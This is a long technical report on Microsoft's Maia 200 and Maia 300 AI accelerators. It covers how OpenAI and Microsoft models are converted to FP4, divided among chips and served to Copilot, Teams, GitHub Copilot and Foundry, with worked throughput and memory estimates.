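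Microsoft also plans to run prefill and decode on separate groups of Maia 300 chips and size each group independently, so a service that reads long documents would get more prefill chips and a chat service would get more decode chips. The prefill group must send the key-value cache to the decode group before decode can start, and InfoQ reports that this transfer stays on the same Ethernet network as the chips' other traffic. Sending the 43 GB cache of Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens would take about 31 milliseconds even at the full network speed of a Maia 200 chip, which is roughly how long a user expects to wait for the next token.

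### A million chips or 300,000

In October, Reuters reported that Microsoft plans to deploy "potentially more than a million" Maia 300 chips in 2027 to support its internal AI services. The word "potentially" makes this plan much weaker than a commitment.

The figure of "more than a million" chips is roughly consistent with the "multi-gigawatt" power plan. At 96 chips per rack, a million chips would fill about 10,400 racks, or 81 full superpods. At 167 kilowatts per rack, they would draw 1.7 gigawatts. If cooling and power-supply losses added 15%, the total would be two gigawatts.

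If Microsoft kept adding a gigawatt of capacity per quarter, a million chips would use over 40% of a year's additions, not counting cooling. If the 3.5-fold gain per chip held in practice, they would produce as many tokens as 3.5 million Maia 200 chips.

Two months earlier, on 11 August, *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) gave a much smaller number, reporting that Microsoft was seeking capacity at TSMC for more than 300,000 chips in 2027. This number comes from a press report and describes a request. TSMC could grant less, or Microsoft could ask for more later.

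The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, since a million is more than 300,000, but few people would describe a request for a million chips as "more than 300,000". Microsoft may have raised its request between August and October. The August figure could also have been a minimum that Microsoft wanted to secure early, and the million the most it hoped to install.

A difference in counting is a less likely explanation. Each Maia 300 package combines several smaller chips, called chiplets, so 300,000 finished accelerators could contain a million pieces of silicon. But the Reuters report uses "chips" for the units that go 96 to a rack. 300,000 of those would fill 3,125 racks and draw only about half a gigawatt, far short of a multi-gigawatt deployment, though Microsoft may expect most of the gigawatts to come after 2027.

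The figures are consistent if the August one was a minimum or an early request, but neither report shows that it was. Until Microsoft reports installations, the one million figure is best read as the upper end of its ambitions for 2027.

Reaching it will take enough HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, as well as TSMC's cooperation. HBM4 is likely to stay scarce throughout 2027. Each Maia 300 needs eight stacks, so a million chips would need eight million and 300,000 would need 2.4 million.

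Microsoft also depends on data center capacity from other companies, and some of it is running late. Reuters, in its coverage of the Maia plan, cited Microsoft's forecast of more than $175 billion in capital spending for 2026. On the October call, chief financial officer Amy Hood lowered this to about $170 billion because of the delays, and said some of the late capacity will arrive in the first half of 2027. She expected spending to accelerate in those months, mainly on GPUs and ordinary processors. She did not mention Maia, though she may have used "GPUs" to mean all accelerators.

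### What Microsoft learned from running Maia 200

According to ANI, Microsoft said that its experience running AI services on Maia 200 had informed the development of Maia 300. ANI's report does not describe a specific problem in Iowa or Arizona, or a change Microsoft made because of one.

The timing limits how much that experience can have shaped the new chip. Microsoft wrote in its January launch post that it was already designing future generations, when the first racks had only just come online. By 12 October it had a prototype, pictured in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026). Because manufacturing takes months after a chip's design is finished, data from live services had at most a few months to influence the silicon. The rack, the network and the software can change later, so lessons from the data centers probably had more effect there. Tests and simulations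 of Maia 200 from before its launch could also have influenced the new chip.

Microsoft put far more of Maia 300's resources into memory bandwidth than into arithmetic, which hints at what it wanted to improve. This matches its practice of slowing Maia 200's arithmetic units during decode. Maia 300 also has new instructions for softmax, which models use to weigh earlier tokens against one another, and for converting numbers between formats. Both operations take time between the large matrix multiplications, and their share of the total time grows as the multiplications get faster.

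The move from direct links among four chips to switches among 96 suggests that the tray had become too small a unit. A trillion-parameter model leaves so little memory free in a Maia 200 tray that the caches of a few very long conversations could fill it. Microsoft says it designed Maia 300 for long documents and conversations, quick chat replies and agents that call a model many times in a row. Fast switches throughout the rack let a model and its caches spread over many trays with less of a slowdown when data moves between them.

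Microsoft kept much of the older system, including Ethernet and the use of software to plan data movement in advance. It dropped the separate trays for the host processors, the ordinary computers that feed work to the accelerators. Each Maia 300 tray has its own host processor, memory and storage. If a rack runs short of chips, the scheduling software can use spare ones already running in another rack of the superpod, and programmers do not have to rewrite the model's low-level routines.

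## Serving OpenAI's models

Microsoft named one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, when it announced Maia 200 in January 2026. Serving a model means keeping a copy of its weights loaded on a group of chips and using it to answer requests. OpenAI trains the model, and Microsoft runs its own copy for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for businesses that buy access through Foundry.

ChatGPT requests may never run on Maia 200. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, and in its launch post Microsoft said that GPT-5.2 on Maia 200 would benefit Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but did not mention ChatGPT.

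### The terms that allow it

To move a model to a new kind of chip, engineers need its weights, its architecture (the plan of its layers) and the inference code that runs it. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its rights to OpenAI's technology only briefly, as "inclusive of model and infrastructure" for use in products like Copilot.

The two companies signed a more detailed agreement that October. Microsoft (2025) wrote in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032, while its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end by 2030. Architecture, weights, inference code and anything related to data center hardware and software do not count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them, which it needs to adapt a model to Maia 200.

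The companies amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. The products will still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to. A new model can launch on Azure's GPUs while engineers prepare a version for Maia.

The summary that Microsoft and OpenAI both published in April does not repeat the October list of rights. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change, so the rights to weights and code presumably still apply. The summaries include no limit on the type of chip, but the full contract is not public.

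Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Computing is therefore a larger part of Microsoft's cost of selling answers from OpenAI models, which gives it more reason to want a cheaper chip. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September, about 11% of the company's total, but none of that revenue can be traced to a particular chip.

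### Which models run on the chip

In January, Microsoft promised that GPT-5.2 would run on Maia 200. In August, Xu and colleagues wrote that the chip was in production in Microsoft's fleet. On 12 October, Reuters reported that the chip was already running OpenAI models delivered on Azure, but did not name them. A day later, Peddie also listed OpenAI's models without naming any.

GPT-5.2 appears to be the only OpenAI model that Microsoft has publicly linked to Maia 200 by name. It is unknown whether any of its successors run on the chip. According to Peddie, the chip was running Copilot in October, and Foundry was due to follow by the end of the year. Most of the chip's OpenAI work in October therefore probably came from Copilot.

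### Converting the weights

Large models usually finish training with most of their weights stored as 16-bit numbers. A trillion such weights take up 2,000 GB, which would need three trays of Maia 200 chips. In FP4, they take up about 500 GB and fit on one tray.

The standard FP4 format that Maia 200 supports works on groups of 32 weights. The conversion software uses the largest weight in each group to pick a power of two as the group's scaling factor. It divides every weight by that factor and rounds the result to the nearest value that four bits can express. In the more common of the chip's two FP4 layouts, those values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To use a weight, the chip multiplies the stored value by the scaling factor.

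The table shows this process for four invented weights. In the first case, 0.090 is the largest weight in the group, and the scaling factor is 1/64. In the second, the group also contains a weight of 0.8, which raises the factor to 1/8.

| Original weight | Divided by 1/64 | Rounded | Value the model uses | Value if the group contains 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.094 | 0.063 |
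| 0.050 | 3.20 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| 0.020 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single large weight can thus erase the differences between the other weights in its group, which is why the groups are small. Many of the errors look large individually but cancel out, because each result in the model is a sum of thousands of products.

Software converts the weights once, before the model goes into service. The intermediate values are different for every request, so the chip must convert them as it runs. It can round to the nearest value, or round up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Random rounding keeps small errors from all being in the same direction.

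Engineers can leave sensitive layers in a wider format, but Maia 200 multiplies 16-bit numbers at an eighth of its FP4 speed, and each one takes four times the space of an FP4 number. Keeping 5% of a trillion weights in 16 bits instead of FP4 would add 75 GB.

Maia 100 used Microsoft's own number formats. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* notes that the change to standard formats makes models easier to move between chips, though it gives up whatever advantage the old formats had. Weights prepared for Nvidia's own 4-bit format, for example, still need another conversion, because that format uses groups of 16 and a different kind of scaling factor.

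### Dividing the model among chips

Each Maia 200 has 28 network links, and each link carries 50 GB/s in each direction. Twenty links connect directly to the other three chips in the tray and provide 1,000 GB/s. The other eight connect to switches and provide 400 GB/s. The switches in a rack have a third as many links to other racks as to their own chips, so if all 48 chips in a rack send data to other racks at once, each gets about 133 GB/s.

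Tensor parallelism causes the heaviest traffic, so engineers try to keep it inside the tray. It can also divide the key-value cache along with the weights, so that each chip stores the keys and values for its own part of the calculation.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing calculation picks a few for each token. Engineers can spread the experts over many trays. The chips then send each token's intermediate values to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results.

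Software can't plan this traffic fully in advance, because the choice of experts depends on the token. On Maia 200, the program sets up the possible transfers beforehand. When a tile finishes the routing calculation, its control processor starts the transfers it needs without waiting for a central processor.

This kind of exchange, in which every chip sends different data to every other, peaked at 655 GB/s in Microsoft's tests, which ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference. Adding up partial results reached almost 1,300 GB/s in the same tests. OpenAI has not published GPT-5.2's size or layout, and Microsoft has not described how it divides the model.

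### What can go wrong in the move from GPUs

A model rarely produces exactly the same numbers on two kinds of chip. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and Maia 200 splits its sums differently from a GPU. This usually doesn't change what the model writes. But if two candidates for the next token, or two experts, are almost tied, a tiny change can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterward may differ.

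Engineers can compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to each possible next token, and their scores on thousands of test questions. They learn little from comparing replies word for word, because a different reply is not necessarily worse.

Lower precision is a more serious risk because it can make the model slightly worse on average. It may also affect some tasks more than others. For example, one early error might ruin a long calculation even if short answers are as good as before.

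Then there are ordinary programming errors. Microsoft has to write new versions of the model's main calculations for Maia 200, where software controls the movement of data directly. If a program gives the wrong synchronization signal, a matrix unit could start multiplying before all its data has arrived. The chip would keep running and produce wrong numbers, perhaps only for certain prompt lengths or batch sizes. (Failing hardware is less of a worry, since the chip's memories have error correction.)

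The published evidence on accuracy is thin. Dighe and Levin refer to "industry results" as evidence that FP4 can preserve accuracy, and Microsoft's development kit includes tools for converting models and checking the outcome. Xu and colleagues compared the output of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with existing GPU versions and found it correct. But that test used two-byte weights, so it didn't cover FP4 or FP8. Neither the paper nor Microsoft's January posts compare GPT-5.2's answers on Maia 200 with its answers on GPUs.

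### One request, step by step

GPT-5.2's size is not public, so the numbers from here on are for a hypothetical model. It has a trillion weights in FP4, uses all of them for every token, and runs on one tray of four chips. Its intermediate values are in FP8, and its cache takes as much space per token as Llama 3 70B's. A user sends a 4,000-token prompt, which includes the operator's standing instructions, and gets a 300-token reply.

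A request first reaches an ordinary server in Azure, which turns its text into tokens. Scheduling software then picks a group of chips that has the model loaded and enough free memory for another conversation. Microsoft has not published its rules for choosing between Maia 200 and GPUs.

In prefill, the tray processes the whole prompt. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 4,000 tokens need 8 quadrillion operations. At the tray's peak FP8 speed, about 20 petaFLOPS, that takes 0.4 seconds. Xu and colleagues give 0.3 to 4 seconds as an example of how long a service may take to produce the first token. A prompt of 40,000 tokens would take 4 seconds, the top of that range, even at peak speed.

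Long prompts also need more time for attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. ServeTheHome reports that one chip peaks at 1.65 petaFLOPS for attention, about a third of its FP8 peak, so attention takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations.

As each layer processes the prompt, the chips write that layer's keys and values to their HBM. By the end of prefill, this conversation's cache takes up 1.3 GB across the four chips, and the model has produced the first token of the reply.

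Prefill and decode can run on the same chips or on different ones. If they share a tray, a 0.4-second prefill delays other users' replies by about a dozen tokens, unless the software splits it into short pieces and runs them between decode steps. If they are on separate trays in the same rack, the prefill tray has to send the cache to the decode tray. Sending a 1.3 GB cache over the links to the switches would take just under a millisecond. Xu and colleagues mention separate groups of chips as an option, but Microsoft has not disclosed whether it uses them for OpenAI's models on Maia 200.

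During decode, the conversation joins a batch with others. In each step, the tray takes the latest token of every conversation and produces a list of probabilities for each conversation's next token. The software picks one token from each list, and the chips add its keys and values to that conversation's cache.

The server turns the new tokens back into text and streams it to the user while the tray works on the next step. When the model produces the token that marks the end of a reply, the software can free that conversation's cache and give its place in the batch to a waiting request while the other conversations continue.

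### The limits for 256 users

The weights leave 364 GB of the tray's 864 GB of memory for caches. Each of 256 users therefore gets about 1.42 GB, just enough for the 4,300 tokens in the example.

Together, the four chips can read 28 TB/s. Reading the 500 GB of weights takes about 18 milliseconds, so the tray can complete at most 56 decode steps per second. The tray also has to read the caches in every step. If all the memory is full, a step takes 31 milliseconds, and the limit falls to about 32 steps per second. Each step produces one token per user, so at that limit all 256 users together get about 8,300 tokens per second.

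| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 GB | 18 ms | 56 | 56 |
| 42 | 560 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 2,100 |
| 128 | 682 GB | 24 ms | 41 | 5,300 |
| 256 | 864 GB | 31 ms | 32 | 8,300 |

Operators want large batches because going from one user to 256 multiplies the tray's output by almost 150 and slows each reply by only about 40%. But the full tray just misses the typical target of 20 to 30 milliseconds per token. An operator who needed 20 milliseconds could serve only 42 users at a time, at about four times the cost per token.

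Arithmetic is close to being a limit too. At 256 users, the multiplications take about 25 milliseconds per step at peak FP8 speed. The chips can do them while reading from memory, so the multiplications add little time if the two overlap well.

If the model were a mixture of experts in which each token used 8 of 256 experts per layer, a single conversation would need only about 3% of the expert weights in each step and could run much faster than 56 tokens per second. With 256 conversations using different experts, the tray would still have to read almost all the expert weights.

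### Why real speeds are lower

The example assumes the chips read memory at peak speed, but Maia 200 reached at most 56% of its peak bandwidth in Xu and colleagues' matrix multiplication tests. At that rate, the tray's 8,300 tokens per second would fall to about 4,600. Reading the weights alone would take 32 milliseconds, so even a single user would wait longer than the target for each token.

Microsoft could fix this by spreading the model over two trays, which would halve the time to read the weights. A model that fits on four chips may therefore run on eight for speed. The 56% figure may also be too low for a very large model, because Xu and colleagues attribute the low bandwidth to the small matrices in those tests.

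The simple sum also overstates the available memory. Each group of 32 weights needs an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds 31 GB for a trillion weights. If 5% of the weights also stay in 16 bits, the space for caches shrinks from 364 GB to about 260 GB, enough for 180 users.

The chips also have to exchange partial results. Suppose the invented model has 100 layers and passes 30,000 numbers per token from each layer to the next. With 256 users and two exchanges per layer, the exchanges would take roughly 2 to 4 milliseconds per step at the peak speed that ServeTheHome reports. Software can overlap part of that time with other work.

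Prefill takes far more time than decoding. The tray needs 0.4 seconds to process the example's prompt, while writing the reply uses the equivalent of about 0.04 seconds of its full decode capacity. A tray doing both could finish little more than two requests per second, or about 700 reply tokens. If the model were a mixture of experts that used a twentieth of its weights for each token, prefill would take 0.02 seconds, and the same tray could write over 5,000 reply tokens per second. For the same total size, the model's design can matter more than any of the other corrections.

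In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single step. When the drafted tokens are correct, each user gets more than one token per step.

The only speed that Xu and colleagues publish for a complete language model is 2,434 tokens per second, for Qwen 2.5 7B on one chip in a conversation with 16,384 earlier tokens. They put this at more than 70% of their estimated maximum. But by their own figures, the chip has to read about 14 GB of weights and 0.9 GB of cache for each token, which at 7 TB/s allows at most about 460 tokens per second for one conversation. The test may have run a dozen or so conversations at once, or the figure may be missing a decimal point (243.4 would be plausible). Either way, it is a poor guide to how fast a model hundreds of times larger would run.

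### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft has not published the share of its OpenAI traffic that Maia 200 handles, and the existing statements are consistent with almost any share. Based on the theoretical figures above, a full cluster of 1,536 trays could generate about 1.1 trillion tokens a day. Xu and colleagues estimate that all such AI systems worldwide generate at least 1.2 trillion a day, and they call that estimate conservative. A few racks serving a small part of Copilot would generate a tiny fraction of that, and Reuters could still accurately report that the chip was running OpenAI models.

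The speed of those models on Maia 200 is not public either. A speed figure would be useful only with the model's name, the number formats, the lengths of the prompt and reply, the number of chips and the batch size. In the worked example, the same tray produces a total of 56 or 8,300 tokens per second, depending only on how many people are using it.

Users probably can't tell which chip answered them. Peddie points out that changing the hardware doesn't necessarily change the model a customer sees, and Microsoft has announced no label identifying the chip. Response times are a weak clue because they also depend on how busy the service is and the distance to the data center. Someone who could see the model's exact token probabilities might send the same prompt many times and get two slightly different sets of numbers. That would suggest two kinds of hardware or software, but two generations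 of Nvidia GPU could produce the same pattern.

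## Copilot, Teams and GitHub Copilot

By late 2026, Microsoft was running Copilot in production on Maia 200, and probably at least one Teams feature too. GitHub Copilot was due to follow. Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Microsoft 365 Copilot works in the Office programs and in Teams, its program for meetings and workplace chat. Cowork is an agent for office tasks. GitHub Copilot helps programmers on GitHub, the code-hosting service Microsoft owns.

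### Status from January to December 2026

Microsoft's launch post in January listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products that would benefit from Maia 200, but did not mention Teams or GitHub Copilot. In October, Scott Guthrie wrote that the chip was serving production workloads, including Microsoft Copilot, according to an ANI report in Times of Oman. On 28 January, Nadella had described the Copilot work as still to come, so it probably began between then and October.

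Guthrie's "Microsoft Copilot" could mean Microsoft 365 Copilot, the consumer chatbot, or both. The January promise concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy for office workers. But in September, Microsoft rebuilt the Copilot app to combine the consumer chatbot with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, as Yeung reported in *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* (2026).

The evidence that Teams uses Maia 200 is indirect. Nadella claimed an efficiency gain of up to 1.7 times from the chip across "experiences" in Teams and Copilot, which implies that some Teams feature was running on it, but ANI does not name the feature.

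| Product | January 2026 | October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Planned | "Microsoft Copilot" in production | No further detail |
| Teams | Not named | Some features apparently running | No further detail |
| Cowork | Not named | Not named for Maia 200 | Unknown |
| GitHub Copilot | Not named | Due by the end of the year | New models, but no known move to Maia 200 |

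The headline of Moore's *Microsoft unveils Maia 300, its most powerful AI chip yet* (2026) links Cowork to the next chip instead, suggesting that Maia 300 might improve Teams, Copilot and Cowork.

### A chat needs a quick first word

A question to Copilot may be ten words long, but the prompt also contains standing instructions and often passages from the user's emails and documents. The chips must process all of it before the user sees any of the answer.

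The hypothetical model from the previous section, with a trillion weights on one tray, needs 0.4 seconds to process a 4,000-token prompt. The reply then appears at 20 milliseconds per token, which is much faster than most people read, so users would hardly notice a further increase in speed.

The wait for the first word is easier to notice, and it depends on what else the tray is processing. A 15,000-token document ahead in the queue delays the chat's reply by 1.5 seconds.

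The speed target also means that each chat reply uses more of the tray's capacity. Keeping to 20 milliseconds per token limits the batch to 42 users, so decoding a 300-token reply uses about 0.14 seconds of the tray's total capacity, compared with 0.04 seconds in a full batch of 256 users.

### A meeting summary can wait

People speak at roughly 150 words per minute, so an hour-long meeting produces about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. Speaker names, times and instructions might bring the prompt to 15,000 tokens. The summary might be 400 tokens long.

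Prefill takes 1.5 seconds at the tray's peak speed, not counting attention. Each summary's key-value cache takes up 5 GB, so the tray has room for 72 summaries at a time, compared with the 256 chats. Fewer replies therefore share each read of the weights, but writing one summary still uses only about 0.17 seconds of the tray's capacity, a ninth of what prefill uses.

Usually nobody is watching as the summary appears, so the scheduling software can hold the job for a minute, fill the tray's memory completely and let each token take longer. This flexibility may be necessary because many meetings end on the hour or half hour. If 1,000 of these meetings ended at eleven o'clock, one tray would need 28 minutes to summarize them all, and ten trays would need less than three.

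### An agent makes many calls

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes the next instruction. Microsoft's Autopilot, an agent the company folded into Copilot in September, works on its own over long stretches, according to Yeung.

Suppose a programming agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and makes 50 calls to the model. In each call, the model writes 300 tokens, and the result of the command adds another 700. By the end, the context is almost 60,000 tokens long.

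If the tray discarded its cache after every call, it would reprocess the entire context on the next one. Over the 50 calls, that comes to 1.7 million tokens and almost three minutes of prefill. If the tray keeps the cache, it processes only the 44,300 new tokens, which takes about 4.4 seconds.

| | Chat | Meeting summary | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Prompt tokens to process | 4,000 | 15,000 | 44,300 with the cache kept |
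| Tokens written | 300 | 400 | 15,000 |
| Prefill, in tray time | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 4.4 s |
| Decode, in tray time | 0.14 s | 0.17 s | about 14 s |
| Cache at the end | 1.4 GB | 5 GB | 19 GB |

These figures are theoretical minimums for an invented model, and they leave out attention, which adds the most when contexts are long. They still show that prefill dominates the summary and decode dominates the agent task, as long as the cache is kept between calls.

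While a test runs for a minute, the agent's 19 GB cache sits unused in HBM that could hold the caches of 13 chats. The software can move the cache elsewhere and fetch it back. Fetching it from another tray in the same rack would take about 12 milliseconds at the full speed of the network links. Rebuilding it from the text would take 6 seconds, plus the time to compute attention.

Decode speed also matters more to the agent's user than to a chat user. At 20 milliseconds per token, writing 15,000 tokens takes five minutes, and most of them are not useful to read as they appear. A developer waiting for a finished change would therefore benefit from a faster model or a tray serving fewer requests at once.

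### What Microsoft gains by owning the product and the chip

The most obvious scheduling benefit of the integration Microsoft advertises is knowing how urgent a request is. A company that only rents out accelerators may not know whether a 15,000-token prompt comes from a person who is waiting or from a job that could run ten minutes later. Microsoft Teams can attach that information to the request.

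Microsoft could run summaries on different trays from chats, or run them when chat traffic is low. It could also send every call from one agent to the tray that already holds that agent's cache. Microsoft can tune individual Maia 200 chips for prefill or decode, so it could give each product a suitable mix of the two.

Product teams can also change the prompt to suit the hardware. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if every Copilot prompt starts with the same instructions, a tray can process them once and reuse the result for all its users. If 2,500 of a chat's 4,000 tokens are shared instructions, prefill falls from 0.4 seconds to 0.15, and all the chats on the tray can share one copy of that part of the cache. This works only if text that varies between users, such as a name, comes after the shared instructions.

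Other companies can do much of this without owning a chip. Cloud providers commonly discount work that can wait, and they can reuse the computation for the opening that a customer's prompts share. Microsoft has the advantage of not having to persuade a customer to redesign a product or accept a delay. How much it uses that advantage on Maia 200 is unknown.

Microsoft also decides which products get scarce hardware. *微软CEO深度访谈* (卜), a Chinese account of an interview Nadella gave in June 2026, reports that he described three demands on Microsoft's computing power: Azure customers, its own applications such as GitHub and Microsoft 365, and research. Nadella said Microsoft had declined to sell raw GPU capacity to several new AI laboratories, although the sales would have been easy revenue. In July, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Copilot was getting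 chips ahead of Azure customers.

Maia 200 could ease that conflict. Microsoft can rent out any GPU that Copilot no longer needs, even to a customer with no interest in Microsoft's chip.

Pricing gives Microsoft another reason to put Copilot on cheaper hardware. When a company pays a fixed monthly fee per employee, each extra token costs Microsoft money without adding revenue. An agent that works all day could use far more tokens than a chat. In the June interview, Nadella said software would move to a subscription plus usage charges, and gave Cowork as an example of where those charges would apply.

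Microsoft is also trying to keep some work out of its data centers. Yeung describes Hybrid Intelligence, an approach Microsoft introduced in October, in which a Windows computer handles some tasks itself and uses the cloud for more complex ones. If users adopt it, the requests that still reach the data centers will probably have longer prompts and take more steps on average.

### Which models answer

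GPT-5.2 is the only OpenAI model that Microsoft named for the Maia 200. Technology Record's *Microsoft debuts Maia 200, its most powerful and efficient AI chip* describes it as the model behind Microsoft 365 Copilot. In October, Peddie also listed Microsoft's own models and open-source model families as running on the chip, but he did not match any model to a product.

GitHub Copilot lets developers choose from several models, so Microsoft could move some of them to Maia 200 without moving the rest. It can move only models whose weights it holds, such as OpenAI's and its own. Microsoft could truthfully announce that GitHub Copilot runs on Maia 200 once one of its models does.

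Microsoft's own coding models would be convenient to start with. Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) reports that the company introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash on 2 June and made it available in every tier of GitHub Copilot. The model's 5 billion parameters take up 5 GB in FP8, so it would fit on a single Maia 200 chip with more than 200 GB to spare. The chip could read the weights in 0.7 milliseconds, which in theory would give one user up to 1,400 tokens per second. At that rate, the agent's 15,000 tokens would take 11 seconds instead of five minutes. Reading the cache and the usual inefficiencies would slow this down considerably, but a small model would still be far faster than the trillion-weight example.

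On 17 November, GitHub (2026) added two successors. MAI Code 2 is for complex work such as debugging and changes across many files, and MAI Code 2 Flash is a cheaper model for routine edits. This division suits the hardware because simple edits don't have to run on a large model.

The new models do not show that GitHub Copilot has moved to Maia 200, because Microsoft could serve them on GPUs. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Cheaper chips could contribute to that price, but so could a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

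Microsoft released the models at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers, which would have been a natural occasion to announce the move. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists virtual machines based on Cobalt 200, Microsoft's own general-purpose processor, among the highlights, but not Maia. As of early December, Microsoft does not appear to have announced that GitHub Copilot runs on Maia 200. Its target date is the end of the month.

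### How many people use it

Microsoft has not disclosed how many Copilot users or requests Maia 200 serves, or what share of Copilot's traffic it handles. Yeung reports that Microsoft has roughly 450 million commercial seats, which are accounts that organizations pay for, and that fewer than 7% of them have paid Copilot subscriptions, or fewer than 32 million. This figure doesn't measure how often those people use Copilot, and it excludes users of the free version.

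For a rough sense of scale, suppose 30 million people each sent ten chats like the one above, spread evenly over an eight-hour working day. That would be about 10,400 requests per second. The trillion-weight model would need around 5,600 trays to answer them, or almost four Maia 200 clusters of the maximum size. If the model used only a twentieth of its weights for each token, prefill would take so much less computation that about 1,700 trays would be enough, slightly more than one such cluster. The actual need would be higher in both cases, because traffic has peaks and chips fall short of their theoretical speed.

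Serving all paid Copilot users would therefore probably take thousands of chips, even with an efficient model.

On 12 October, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon* that Microsoft expects its Maia chips to take on "most of the AI work" for Copilot and the company's other products. "Most" would mean more than half of the work by some measure, which is more specific than "primary", the word used in other accounts of the plan. But the plan covers the whole Maia family, so it does not imply that Maia 200 handled most of Copilot's work in October.

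### Faults, delays and changes in quality

ANI's account of the October announcement contains no mention of faults, delays or changes in the quality of Copilot's answers linked to Maia 200. This is weak evidence that the move went smoothly, since the account relays what Microsoft's executives wrote. User complaints would also be inconclusive, because if a meeting summary left out a decision, the cause could be the model, the transcript or the instructions.

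Yeung reports that a major outage on 12 November cut off access to Outlook and other Microsoft 365 programs. Sending and opening email does not require an AI accelerator, so the outage alone is not evidence of a problem with Maia 200.

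## Foundry and access for outside developers

A company outside Microsoft could use Maia 200 by calling a model that runs on the chip in Microsoft Foundry, or by writing software for the chip and running its own model on it. As of early December 2026, Foundry had not started using the chip but was due to by the end of the year. Microsoft had released a preview of the programming tools for companies with their own models, but apparently was not renting out machines with the chip.

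### Calling a model through Foundry

A developer picks a model in Foundry and writes a program that sends prompts to a web address and receives the replies. Azure assigns the machines that run the model. If Microsoft moved the model from GPUs to Maia 200, the program would keep working unchanged, and the developer would pay the same unless Microsoft changed its prices. In its January launch post, Microsoft promised Foundry a "performance per dollar advantage", but it could pass that advantage on to customers as lower prices or keep it as profit.

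Neither the post nor Microsoft's European press release gave a date for Foundry to start using the chip. The press release said Maia 200 "will accelerate" the service, but TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* reported in January that Foundry was already using the chip.

The October announcement contradicts that. Copilot was running on the chip by then, but Peddie reports that Microsoft had scheduled Foundry to follow by the end of 2026. Reuters wrote at the time that Maia 200 was running OpenAI models "delivered on Azure", which sounds like Foundry but could equally describe Copilot.

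Foundry was still without Maia 200 more than eight months after the chip's launch and about six months after it went live in both Iowa and Arizona, though Microsoft had not set a deadline. Putting the chip to use has evidently taken longer than installing the first racks.

Microsoft has not explained the order. It may have had too few chips for both services. Foundry is also probably harder to move, because Microsoft writes much of the prompt in Copilot and can adjust it, while Foundry's customers send prompts of any length for any purpose. Many of them have tested their products against a particular version of a model, and even an otherwise harmless change in its output could break those products.

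There is no sign yet that the move has happened. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) summarizes the service's news as of 24 November and does not mention Maia. The only accelerators it mentions are the GPUs behind a new training service, where an inference chip would not be expected. The omission is weak evidence that the move hasn't happened, because Microsoft could switch a model to Maia 200 without announcing it. The deadline is still several weeks away.

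As with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft would need to move only one model to Maia 200 to meet the deadline. That model could be MAI Code 2 Flash, which is in preview on Foundry.

### What the software kit contains

For developers who want to program the chip themselves, Microsoft previewed the Maia software development kit (SDK) in January. Its main parts are:

- support for PyTorch, the open-source library, originally from Meta, in which most developers write their models
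- a compiler for Triton, an open-source language that OpenAI designed for writing fast routines for AI chips
- a library of ready-made routines tuned for Maia
- NPL, or Nested Parallel Language, Microsoft's low-level language for the chip
- a simulator and a cost calculator

Dighe and Levin also list a debugger, a profiler that shows where a program spends its time, and tools for converting a model's weights to smaller number formats and checking the result.

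### Moving a model from GPUs

A PyTorch script lists a model's operations in order, such as multiplying two matrices and adding a third, but doesn't specify how a chip carries them out. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for one type of chip. Moving a model to Maia 200 mostly means finding or writing a Maia kernel for each operation in the script.

Maia 200's kernel library should cover the common operations. In a conference talk on Maia 100, Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) compared that chip's kernel library to cuBLAS, Nvidia's collection of matrix routines. They also described two ways of running a PyTorch script. In eager mode, PyTorch sends each operation to the chip as it comes up. In graph mode, it collects the operations first, which lets the software merge several into one kernel and avoid storing intermediate results. Maia 200's development kit has much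 the same parts, so it probably works similarly.

If a model uses only common operations, a developer may get it running with few changes to the script. But companies that serve large models often write their own kernels for the slowest steps, and these take more work to port.

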